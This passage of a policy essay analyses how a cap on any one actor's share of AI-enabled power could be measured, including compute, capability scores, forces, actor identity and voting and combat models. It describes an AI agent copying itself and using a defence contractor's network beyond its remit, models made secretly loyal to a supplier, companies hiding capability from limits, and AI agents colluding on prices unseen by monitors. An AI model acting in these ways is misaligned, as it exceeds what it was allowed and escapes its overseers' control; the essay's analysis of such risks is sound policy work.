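New algorithms don't change relative power if everyone gets them at once, but an actor that keeps them secret can use them to defeat the cap. If five actors have 20 units of compute each and one is a year ahead in algorithms, at the sixfold annual rate, its 20 units do the work of 120. The other four have 80 units between them, so the leader has 60% of the world's effective compute with 20% of the chips. An inspector who counted only chips would miss this advantage, though it could be smaller in practice because the sixfold figure may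 not apply fully to running finished systems.

### How capable the AI is

Measuring what AI systems can do would avoid that problem, and in late 2026 two of the leading developers argued publicly about how to do it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

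OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next fragment. The average of −ln *p* is the model's loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

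*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for measuring perplexity. It argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and that later methods mostly harness that intelligence. Perplexity summarises pretraining in one number. Developers can measure it before the riskier later stages begin, and it does not top out the way ordinary tests do.

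Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with a capability score that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
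|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against pretraining scores below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and banned GPT-4.5, the weaker model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all its progress came from outside pretraining.

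Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that does occur. That trick would be easy to spot, but a company could also change how it splits text into fragments, or train on a different objective. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its makers had hidden.

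Loss scores from different companies are not comparable either. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's scale, yet their capability scores are close, at 176.4 and 179.4. Larsen and colleagues think this is the easy problem to fix, because a third party could put together one set of test texts for every company.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks is more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated audits, the smallest of four recent models scored 3.19 for misbehaviour and the largest 2.67. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to suspect a test. More pretraining carries a risk too, since OpenAI's data show that models with lower loss can do more without written reasoning that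 people can monitor.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI capability could still improve under a perplexity cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow them less than that, since they would concentrate their efforts on everything the cap left out. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start, because once a standard exists people can amend it.

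A combined test score is harder to fake, because a company that wanted to look weaker on it would have to sell a worse product or lie. But the company could keep its best system to itself. In November 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3, almost 7 points above anything it sold. The pace at which top scores rise is also hard to plan for. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before.

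All these proposals limit machines relative to people, not one company relative to another. A ceiling would help laggards catch up in quality while the leader waited, which would reduce one kind of inequality. But Larsen and colleagues point out that the leader could keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then jump ahead very quickly if it broke the agreement.

### Weapons and economic output

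A cap on forces would count soldiers, warheads, ships or drones, much as the interwar naval treaties counted tonnage. It would measure coercive power more directly than a cap on chips, and it would matter most for the danger of a coup. Its main weakness is that AI can change how effective the same equipment is. If two countries have 10,000 drones each, the cap would count them as equal, but if better software lets one country's drones hit their targets three times as often, that country has the stronger force.

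AI would also make civilian goods easier to convert to military use. A robot that stacks shelves or delivers parcels might become a soldier after a software update, and a factory that makes a million of them a month matters more than the weapons an actor has when they are counted. A treaty could also cap production and list convertible machines, but it would then regulate much of the economy, and its drafters would have to guess which of the next century's products could be used in war.

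Economic output covers nearly everything, and statistical offices already measure it, but it is slow to reflect AI-enabled power. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion, less than 0.01% of world output, while the company was using at least about 5% of the world's AI compute. A state that used its AI for weapons or persuasion might show no unusual economic growth.

Output is also easy to move on paper. Ireland's official GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies shifted intellectual property there. Even without such shifts, the ranking of the two largest economies depends on how output is measured. China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates but larger after adjusting for local prices. A country could also breach an output cap by curing diseases and building houses, which a cap should not forbid.

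### Decision authority

Decision authority comes closest to what people fear about power, but it is the hardest to measure. A rule could limit how much of a budget one person may spend without a second signature, how many decisions one office may veto, how many troops or armed robots one person may command, or what share of decisions an AI system may make without human review.

All of these measures can be evaded. An official who may approve up to $100 million alone can sign twenty contracts for $90 million each. Human review can become a formality. Someone who approves 2,400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day spends 12 seconds on each. Vetoes are difficult to compare, because blocking a parking scheme and blocking a declaration of war each count as one. Limits on command are the most promising, since armies already keep exact records of who may give orders to whom, but they fail if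 the machines are secretly loyal to someone else.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, suggest measuring how far an AI system acts on its own. They propose three dimensions:

- how rigidly it sticks to its preferences across tasks
- how long it works without asking a human
- how persistently it pursues a goal when something gets in the way

Small programs called probes would read each quality from the model's internal activity and could also turn it up or down, on a scale from −1 to 1. Regulators could then set a ceiling for all systems and lower limits for sensitive uses, such as critical infrastructure. Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the probes work.

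A ceiling on AI agency would limit AI systems, but a power cap needs to limit the people who command them. An army of robots that did nothing without its commander's approval and gave up any goal when he changed his mind would score very low on agency, yet it would be ideal for a coup. Limits on AI autonomy protect people from machines that act alone, so a cap would still have to count how many obedient machines one person commands.

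### One measure or several

Every measure misses something, but several together should miss less. Kaplan proposes a set of measures for slowing AI development. It would include loss as an early warning, tests of the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved. A cap on power would need a different set, and the strongest candidates are use of compute, capability and command of forces.

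A cap based on several measures could limit their average or limit each one separately. An average can hide dominance in one measure. An actor with 60% of the world's compute, 10% of its forces and 20% of its output averages 30%, and would comply with a one-third cap despite its dominance in AI. Each country would also lobby for weights that lowered its own average. Separate limits avoid both problems but lead to more breaches that threaten nobody, such as when a small country briefly hosts too many data centres. That drawback seems acceptable for compute and armed force, but not for economic output.

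The other choice is whether to fix the definitions or let an institution revise them. Fixed numbers go out of date, as the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold shows. Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower it to 10<sup>25</sup>, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, that tenfold cut makes up for little more than a year of progress. A permanent cap with fixed units would become meaningless while still in force.

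Revisable definitions last longer but move power to whoever revises them. One compromise would fix the percentage and what it applies to, and let a technical body update only the conversion between old and new chips. That body would still have a lot of influence. If an actor held exactly 30% of world compute under a 30% cap, and the body raised the rating of its chips by a tenth, its share would become 32% and it would have to give some compute up. Lowering the rating by a tenth would instead reduce its share to about 28% and let it buy more.

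## Who counts as one actor?

To tell who has breached a cap on compute, someone must decide whose chips to add together, even if compute can be measured perfectly. Suppose a state owns 25% of the world's compute. A firm on its territory owns another 15%, which the government could commandeer in an emergency. An ally owns another 10%, and its chips stop working if the state withholds an authorisation code. Under a 30% cap, the state complies if only its own chips count, but its share is 40% if the firm's chips are included and 50% if the ally's are too.

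These additions describe different abilities. The state could seize the firm's chips and run its own programs on them, but it could only take the ally's chips out of service. If it did that, 90 units would remain in the world, and the state's 40 would be 44.4% of them, not 50%. A cap could therefore set separate limits on the compute each actor can use and the compute it can deny to others.

### The tests in existing law

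Regulators have long had to decide when several holdings really belong to one party, and they draw the line in very different places.

| Law | What regulators add together | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Stakes of all sanctioned owners in a company | 50% |
| UK takeover rules | Voting rights of people acting in concert | 30%, at which they must offer to buy the rest |
| US bank holding law | Voting shares held directly or through others | 25% of any class means control; below 5%, the law presumes no control |
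| US securities disclosure | Shares of people acting as a group | Above 5%, they must disclose their holding |
| EU and UK merger control | Shares, contracts and other sources of influence | No fixed stake |

If the state's investment fund held 26% of the votes in the domestic firm, the state's share of world compute would be 40% under the bank holding test but remain 25% under the sanctions test.

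Ownership is the easiest test to apply, because lawyers can check it from documents. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes the American sanctions test as a bright line that officials have historically applied to nominal ownership, not control. OFAC, the Treasury office that runs the sanctions, adds together the stakes of different sanctioned people, so a company is blocked if two of them own 25% each (OFAC, 2014). But the rule doesn't cover a company that a sanctioned person runs without owning half of it.

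Chains of companies can also get around the 50% rule. In an example from ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, a sanctioned person owns 25% of each of two companies, which each own half of a third. The rule doesn't cover the third company, because the person owns less than 50% of each of the first two. It would cover the third company if the person owned half of one company that owned half of the third, even though the person's indirect stake is 25% in both cases.

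Governments can also bargain over the test for who counts as one actor. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on listed companies to foreign firms that those companies own by half or more. The change was meant to close a loophole, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) reports that six weeks later the department suspended the change until November 2026, unless the suspension is extended. In exchange, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China suspended new export controls on rare earths. Parties to a permanent cap would face the same temptation to bargain over the counting rule, since a new rule can change everyone's share even if no chips change hands.

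A voting-control test catches some owners that a 50% test misses, but a party can have great influence without any votes. Merger law therefore considers practical influence. The European Union's Merger Regulation (2004) defines control as "the possibility of exercising decisive influence", whether through rights, contracts or any other means. An older European Commission notice, reproduced by Lexploria, says this possibility is enough even if nobody exercises the influence, much as republicans say of a master's power. It adds that in exceptional cases, dependence on a supplier can amount to control when combined with other links.

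The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to apply this kind of test to an AI company. Its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), addresses whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion and had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, but it could not appoint a director. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without giving Microsoft notice. He was back four days later, and Microsoft's possible role in his return prompted the investigation.

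After 15 months, the authority concluded that Microsoft had a high level of "material influence" over OpenAI's policy but did not control it, and that there is no clear line between the two. One reason it did not find control was that the companies had loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply compute during the investigation. Under a cap on use, a material influence test would count all of OpenAI's compute, roughly a tenth of the world's at the end of 2025, toward Microsoft's share, while a control test would count none of it. An actor near its limit could also loosen a contract during an inspection and tighten it again afterward.

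The power to compel matters most for states. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, an American president can make companies fill government orders before other customers' orders. If everything a state can compel others to provide counts as its own, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's compute.

Two states can often control the same chips. If an American company runs a data centre in the Gulf, the host government can seize the building and the US government can order the company to lock its users out. Counting those chips toward both states seems right, although the shares would then add up to more than 100%. Legal restraints are harder to weigh, because a state could lower its count by banning the seizure of AI companies, then repeal the ban on the day it wanted their chips. Stead and Hobbs warn that control of AI systems could change hands instantly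 through hacking, policy, force or coercion. A cautious rule might therefore be to count whatever an actor could take control of within a month.

### Allies and proxies

The remaining legal test, acting in concert, treats people who agree to act together as a single holder. Applying it to states would make every military alliance one actor, which would undermine the cap. Suppose a 30% limit covers alliances as well as their members, and one state reaches 40%. The others would need more than 40% between them to outweigh it, so their coalition would breach the limit too. The same problem arises with any cap, because a coalition can only outweigh a state that has exceeded the cap by exceeding it as well.

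A limit that ignores alliances is no better, because two allies with 30% each would both comply while holding 60% together. They could then gang up on everyone else, as in Simpson's example of the masters and the slave.

Negotiators could set a higher limit for blocs than for members, and past arms treaties have used limits of both kinds. If the limits were 20% for each member and 45% for each bloc, a coalition could lawfully outweigh a state that had broken its limit and reached 40%. But if a bloc reached 45%, the actors outside it would hold 55% and could lawfully combine only 45%, enough to match the bloc but not to outweigh it. Any bloc limit below half has this flaw, and any limit above half permits a bloc stronger than the rest of the world combined.

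A better solution may be to exempt coalitions that form in response to a breach and dissolve afterwards. EU merger law similarly covers only changes of control "on a lasting basis". The exemption would need a trusted way to establish that a breach had occurred, or states would invent breaches whenever they wanted to join forces.

The rule should also distinguish allies from proxies. An ally can refuse to help, as France did when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, while a proxy either can't refuse or would be ruined by refusing. The ally in the opening example is partly a proxy, because the state can switch off its chips. The ally's 10% should therefore count toward the compute the state can deny to others, but the state's 25% shouldn't count toward the ally's total, because the ally can't switch off the state's chips.

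### AI agents, their owners and their real masters

AI agents make it much easier to increase the number of apparent actors. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the systems has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can tell which system did it, or even how many separate agents were involved.

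Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into agents with coherent goals of their own. Thin identity is enough for a cap when agents do what their owner wants. If a general commands 10,000 robots, all of them count toward the general's share.

It fails when the agents are secretly loyal to someone else. Forethought notes that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Suppose an army has 20% of the world's armed robots, and the head of the company that supplied them has secretly made them loyal to himself. Officially he has no robots, but in a coup he would control all of the army's. The robots should count toward the share of whoever they would obey in a conflict, but an inspector could count them that way only after discovering the secret loyalty.

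Forethought recommends auditing models, their training data and the code used to train them. It expects hidden loyalties to be very difficult to detect, especially if the developer is far ahead of the auditors. Under a cap, military systems could therefore count toward their supplier's share as well as their commander's until independent auditors had cleared them. A company that armed several countries might then breach the cap without having done anything wrong, but nobody would have to prove that a hidden loyalty existed before limiting the damage it could do.

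If an AI system acts for itself, there is no owner whose share its power would count toward. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins to explain how the law might treat such systems. If each twin cares only about herself, the law should treat them as two agents, because punishing one won't deter the other. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one agent, or one twin will take the blame while the other carries on. By the same reasoning, AI systems with a common goal should share one allowance under a cap. Otherwise a system could make a hundred copies of itself and let each acquire 1% of the world's compute.

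To make AI agents easier to identify, Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies that have human owners and need a digital certificate for every legal act. A register of these companies would help inspectors see what AI systems control. They argue that the AI in charge of a company would share authority only with systems that shared its goals, since others might waste the company's money and compute. This explains why a single company would come to pursue one coherent set of goals, but not why two companies would have different goals, so the hundred copies could run a hundred companies with the same goals.

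### When rivals run the same model

Copies of one model may act alike even when they work for different people. Suppose ten rival companies each own 10% of the world's compute and all use the same model. They would be ten actors under any legal test based on ownership. But if they rent access to the model, its developer can change or withdraw it for all of them at once, so any measure of what the developer can deny to others should include all ten companies' access. Companies that run their own copies avoid that dependence, but the copies might still coordinate.

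They could do so without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in game theory, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who knows that the other reasons identically may expect the other to make the same choice, and so cooperate.

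*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models. The researchers told each copy only that it was playing against the same model, and let it play once, with no messages. A score of 0 means the copies matched the worst symmetric equilibrium, a standard benchmark for players who cannot coordinate, and 1 means they reached the best joint result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did nearly as well in four, but scored 0.47 to 0.60 in three others, including the prisoner's dilemma.

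Several smaller models did very badly when the two copies had to choose differently to succeed, because both tended to pick the same option. In teams facing three options, nearly all the models tested did worse than the benchmark in most games, though the researchers left out the two strongest models because of the cost. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents choose inconsistently between two plausible conventions. Copies can therefore coordinate in simple situations, but there is little evidence yet that large groups can.

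Models can coordinate better when they are similar, even if they aren't identical. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found better coordination among models from the same family. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared 276 pairs of models and found that pairs with more similar internal representations of text cooperated more. In a game where one model guessed a word from the other's hint, the most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66% more often than the least similar pairs.

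Pricing experiments are closer to what rival owners would worry about. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the model DeepSeek-R1 sell competing products. Two copies with long-term goals settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one copy had only short-term goals, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. The markup was 36% with three copies and 3% with five.

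Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four developers, and measured how much of the extra profit available to a monopoly the sellers captured. Four copies of Claude captured 79%, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. On average, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets, although the market with all four models was significantly less collusive.

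This behaviour undermines the test of acting in concert, which usually requires some kind of agreement. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated trading agents that sustained collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) adds that no single firm's records can reveal collusion, and that monitors can't detect it just by reading an agent's written reasoning. Most of its evidence comes from simulations, so nobody knows how common the problem will be in real markets.

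Copies may also fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) calculates that *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Copies of a small open model had a correlation of about 0.70, so ten of them were worth 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more copies can't raise this above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Ten agents drawn from different models, with a correlation of 0.40, were worth 2.2.

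Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and more accurate models had more correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) cautions that such findings depend on what one assumes independent models would look like, and on the models and questions chosen. A legal threshold for correlation would invite disputes over those choices.

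Shared errors alone are a poor reason to count ten owners as one actor, because they don't let any owner give the others orders. A separate limit on the share of the world's compute or weapons that may run on any one model would address shared errors more directly. If the limit were 30%, the ten companies would need at least four models. By Begin and colleagues' formula, that would raise the number of independent forecasters only from 1.4 to about 2. The limit would do more against hidden loyalties, since someone who secretly compromised one model would gain at most 30% of the compute instead of all of it.

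## How low would the cap have to be?

An actor's share of resources can differ greatly from its share of power. Someone with 2% of the votes can have as much influence as someone with 49%. An army with 40% of the world's weapons might conquer everyone else or lose to them, depending on whether the others fight together. Simple models of voting, fighting and economic growth give a rough idea of which shares are dangerous, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions.

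### Votes

Suppose three actors hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes in an international AI project that decides by simple majority. Any two can outvote the third, so all three have equal power. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, shows this by counting how often each actor is decisive. For every coalition with enough votes to win, count the members whose departure would make it lose. Then:

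index = times this actor is decisive ÷ times any actor is decisive

Any two of the three actors form a winning coalition here, and both members of the pair are decisive. All three together also win, but then nobody is decisive. Each actor therefore holds two of the six decisive positions and has an index of one third. If one of the larger actors buys two points from the other, the holdings become 51, 47 and 2. The buyer then wins every vote alone, and the other two have an index of zero.

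A cap below half prevents any one actor from winning alone, but it doesn't guarantee everyone a say. Under a 30% cap, four actors could hold 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. Any two of the larger ones can win together, and the smallest can never change a result.

The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but allies tend to vote together. Its results also depend on the voting rule. If the project required a two-thirds majority, each 49% holder would have a veto and the 2% holder would have no power. The index applies only to holdings that carry votes, and chips and drones do not.

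### Fighting strength

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a model of battle in which numbers matter more than quality. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it from two equations. Suppose there are *R* red units and *G* green ones, and in each unit of time every red unit destroys *r* green units and every green unit destroys *g* red ones. Then:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

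Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, green must run out of units first. A side's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law. Doubling an army doubles its firepower and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets.

Suppose one actor has 40 of the world's 100 armed robots and three rivals have 20 each, all equally good. If it fights the rivals one at a time, it has √(40² − 20²), or about 35, left after the first battle, 28 after the second and 20 after the third. If the rivals fight together, they win and keep √(60² − 40²), or about 45.

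A low cap doesn't help if the other actors stay divided. MacKay shows that a force split into *N* equal parts and fought one part at a time has only 1/*N* of its united strength. Under a 10% cap, an actor could hold 10 of 100 robots and have a strength of 100, while 90 rivals with one robot each would have a combined strength of only 90 if they fought separately. The actor would narrowly beat them all.

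Quality can also make up for numbers. The actor with 40 robots would draw even with its three rivals combined if its robots were 60²/40², or 2.25, times as good. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, which would make that a lead of about five and a half months. This calculation loosely treats efficiency as fighting quality, but better algorithms might improve a drone's aim much less than that. In cyberwar, though, they might let the leader run more copies of its systems. Because that would increase its numbers, it would need only 1.5 times as many copies to draw even, a lead of less than three months.

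The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima in 1945, where American forces kept daily records. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, found that the law fitted American troop numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.994. But many other formulas had an R² above 0.99, and even a linear law, in which strength is proportional to numbers, reached 0.90. The rate at which each Japanese soldier inflicted losses also seems to have varied greatly from day to day, although the law treats it as constant.

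Most other battles fit badly. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle well, and none consistently fitted better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejects both the linear and the square law for the Ardennes. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) could make the square law fit the Korean War's Inchon–Seoul campaign only by treating it as three separate battles, and a model with constant casualties then fitted just as well. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on its data that failed to establish the square law. MacKay isn't surprised, because the law assumes constant all-against-all slaughter, and armies rarely keep good records in those conditions.

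Drones might make the law even less reliable. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) argues that cheap drones strike in salvos, like missiles, and that troops who gather within their range get killed. Concentrating forces helps only in the short period after one side has suppressed the other's drones. In models of salvo combat, a weaker but well-dispersed force can destroy a stronger one by striking first.

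These doubts don't justify a higher cap. Under the linear law, the actor with 40 robots would find it harder to conquer its rivals one at a time, because it would beat the first, draw with the second and never reach the third. But its robots would need to be only 1.5 times as good as its rivals' to match all three together, instead of 2.25 times. MacKay also shows that something like the linear law may apply, at least early in a battle, when a few vastly superior units face many weaker ones, and a leading AI power might well fight that way.

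### Outgrowing everyone else

An actor could also overtake the rest of the world without fighting. Suppose it has 30% of world output and grows 30% a year while everyone else grows 10%. It would pass half of world output after about five years, when 30 × 1.3<sup>t</sup> = 70 × 1.1<sup>t</sup>. An actor starting from 10% would take about 13 years.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AGI made growth keep accelerating. Once machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce still more output. Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so a country with twice the output of another has twice the growth rate.

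Even the largest country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, because the others could trade with one another. The United States produces about 25%, so the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Forethought thinks the United States could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of 25 to 75 would become 200 to 75, giving the United States about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

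Forethought's main reservation is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. It concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that few people will know any secrets worth leaking once AI systems replace human researchers. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, the commenter argues, if the others neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

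A cap on each actor would not stop a bloc from outgrowing everyone else. If 51 of 100 equal actors outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on. Fear of losing a later round might deter actors from starting, but Forethought doubts that it would, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together.

A company could also grow past the cap too quickly for annual inspections to catch it. In an example from Forethought, a company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, doubles it every month for nine months and ends up with $512 trillion, against about $400 trillion for everyone else. Forethought thinks this is unlikely but plausible. The company would reach a 20% cap during the seventh month and have more than half of the total two months later.

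### Comparing levels

A cap also sets a minimum number of actors. If nobody may hold more than 30%, at least four actors must share the total. The table uses the same toy assumptions for an actor exactly at the cap, with everyone else united against it.

| Cap | Fewest possible holders | Fewest that could hold a majority together | Quality needed to match everyone else | Lead needed, at sixfold a year | Time to pass half, growing 30% a year against 10% |
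|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 2 | 2.25 times | 5 months | 2.4 years |
| 30% | 4 | 2 | 5.4 times | 11 months | 5 years |
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 16 times | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 81 times | 29 months | 13 years |
| 1% | 100 | 51 | 9,801 times | 62 months | 28 years |

Caps above 25% look too high, because two actors could then hold a majority between them. Lowering the cap further adds some time, but not much. Halving it from 20% to 10% means the leader needs another 11 months' head start, but it also doubles the number of actors that must cooperate to resist the leader. No cap on resources alone is low enough to contain an actor that can secretly stay several years ahead in quality.

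### A share or a fixed amount?

An absolute ceiling is easier to obey than a share cap, because an actor needs to know only its own holdings. But it can go out of date, and it can fail to prevent concentration. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) first let each owner have three television stations, then five, seven and twelve, according to *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026), a draft FCC order to repeal the national ownership cap. In 1985 the agency added a limit of 25% of the national audience, because an owner could otherwise have bought its twelve stations in the biggest cities. Congress later abolished the limit on the number of stations and raised the audience limit to 35%, then 39%.

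A share cap gives the leader a reason to help others grow. Under a 30% cap, it may add 3 units of compute for every 7 that the rest of the world adds. Others could also force the leader to give up 3 units by switching off 7 of their own, though few would want to lose that much compute.

Someone must also calculate the world total regularly. US law bars mergers that would give a financial company more than 10% of the industry's liabilities. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015) reports a total of about $21.63 trillion, which put the limit at about $2.16 trillion. In its *Study & Recommendations Regarding Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2011), FSOC, the council of American financial regulators, recommended averaging the total over two years to keep the limit steady. Averaging would distort a cap on compute. If the world's stock of compute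 triples in a year, as it did in 2025, the two-year average is two-thirds of the current total, so a 30% cap becomes a 20% cap in practice.

### When an actor goes over

The banking limit lets a company exceed 10% by growing on its own. A cap on AI-enabled power could not make that exception, since that kind of growth is the most likely route to dominance. The television rule has a more useful exception. According to the FCC's *National Broadcast Television Ownership Rules* (2007), an owner that went over the limit by acquiring a station had two years to comply, but one that went over through population growth didn't have to sell anything.

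An actor that exceeded a compute cap only because others' compute shrank could keep its compute but not add any until its share fell back below the cap. The exception would have to exclude losses the actor caused. Otherwise, an actor with 30 of the world's 100 units of compute could destroy 40 of its rivals' units and lawfully hold half of what was left.

In other cases, the actor could switch off the excess, sell it or share it. Switching it off is the most wasteful option because it also shrinks the world total. Suppose a 30% cap took effect with the United States at 75 units, China at 15, the European Union at 5 and everyone else at 5. As the United States switched off chips, China's share would rise above 30%, so China would have to switch some off too. Both would comply only once they were down to 7.5 units each, leaving the world with 25 units instead of 100. With three actors or fewer,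 switching off chips could not satisfy a 30% cap at all. Idle chips would also make breakout easy, unless inspectors destroyed them.

Nassau County in New York once limited votes in this way. The town of Hempstead was entitled to 24 of the 36 votes on the county board, and a rule cut it to 18, half of the total. Nobody cast the other six votes, so Hempstead had 18 of the remaining 30, or 60%. That would have let it decide alone if the board had lowered the majority to 16, but the board kept it at 19. Nobody could fix the threshold for winning a war like that.

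Selling keeps the chips in use. The United States would have to sell 45 of its 75 units, and China could buy at most 15 before reaching the cap. The other 30 would have to go to countries that now have 10 between them and might lack the power stations to run the extra chips. The United States could also spend the proceeds on something the cap didn't cover, such as research into better algorithms.

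Sharing compute would let other countries use the chips without moving them. It would reduce the owner's power only if the owner could not take the chips back, and a government can usually seize a data centre on its own territory. Sharing models may be more practical. Aarne and Petrie describe a way for other states to run a leader's model privately on their own chips, without being able to copy it and without the leader being able to withdraw it. This would reduce the leader's advantage in model quality but not its share of compute.

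While the industry is growing quickly, installing new chips elsewhere could achieve most of the reduction in the leader's share. If the world's stock of chips tripled from 100 to 300 units in a year, the United States could comply with a 30% cap by growing from 75 to 90 units, without selling any. Others would have to install 185 of the 200 new units, which is probably more than they could absorb in a year. After a second year of tripling, the stock would be 900 units, and the United States could hold 270, more than three times what it started with. A cap phased in over several years of rapid growth would therefore require the leader to give up much less than one imposed after growth had slowed.

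## What happened when shares of power were capped before?

Governments have capped one another's military forces several times in the past century, and American law limits how large a bank can grow by buying other banks. The closest precedent for a cap on one actor's share is a European arms treaty that limited any one state to about a third of the continent's tanks. Most parties kept to most of these limits for years, but they also put money into whatever the limits didn't cover. All of the international caps have now ended.

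### Battleships

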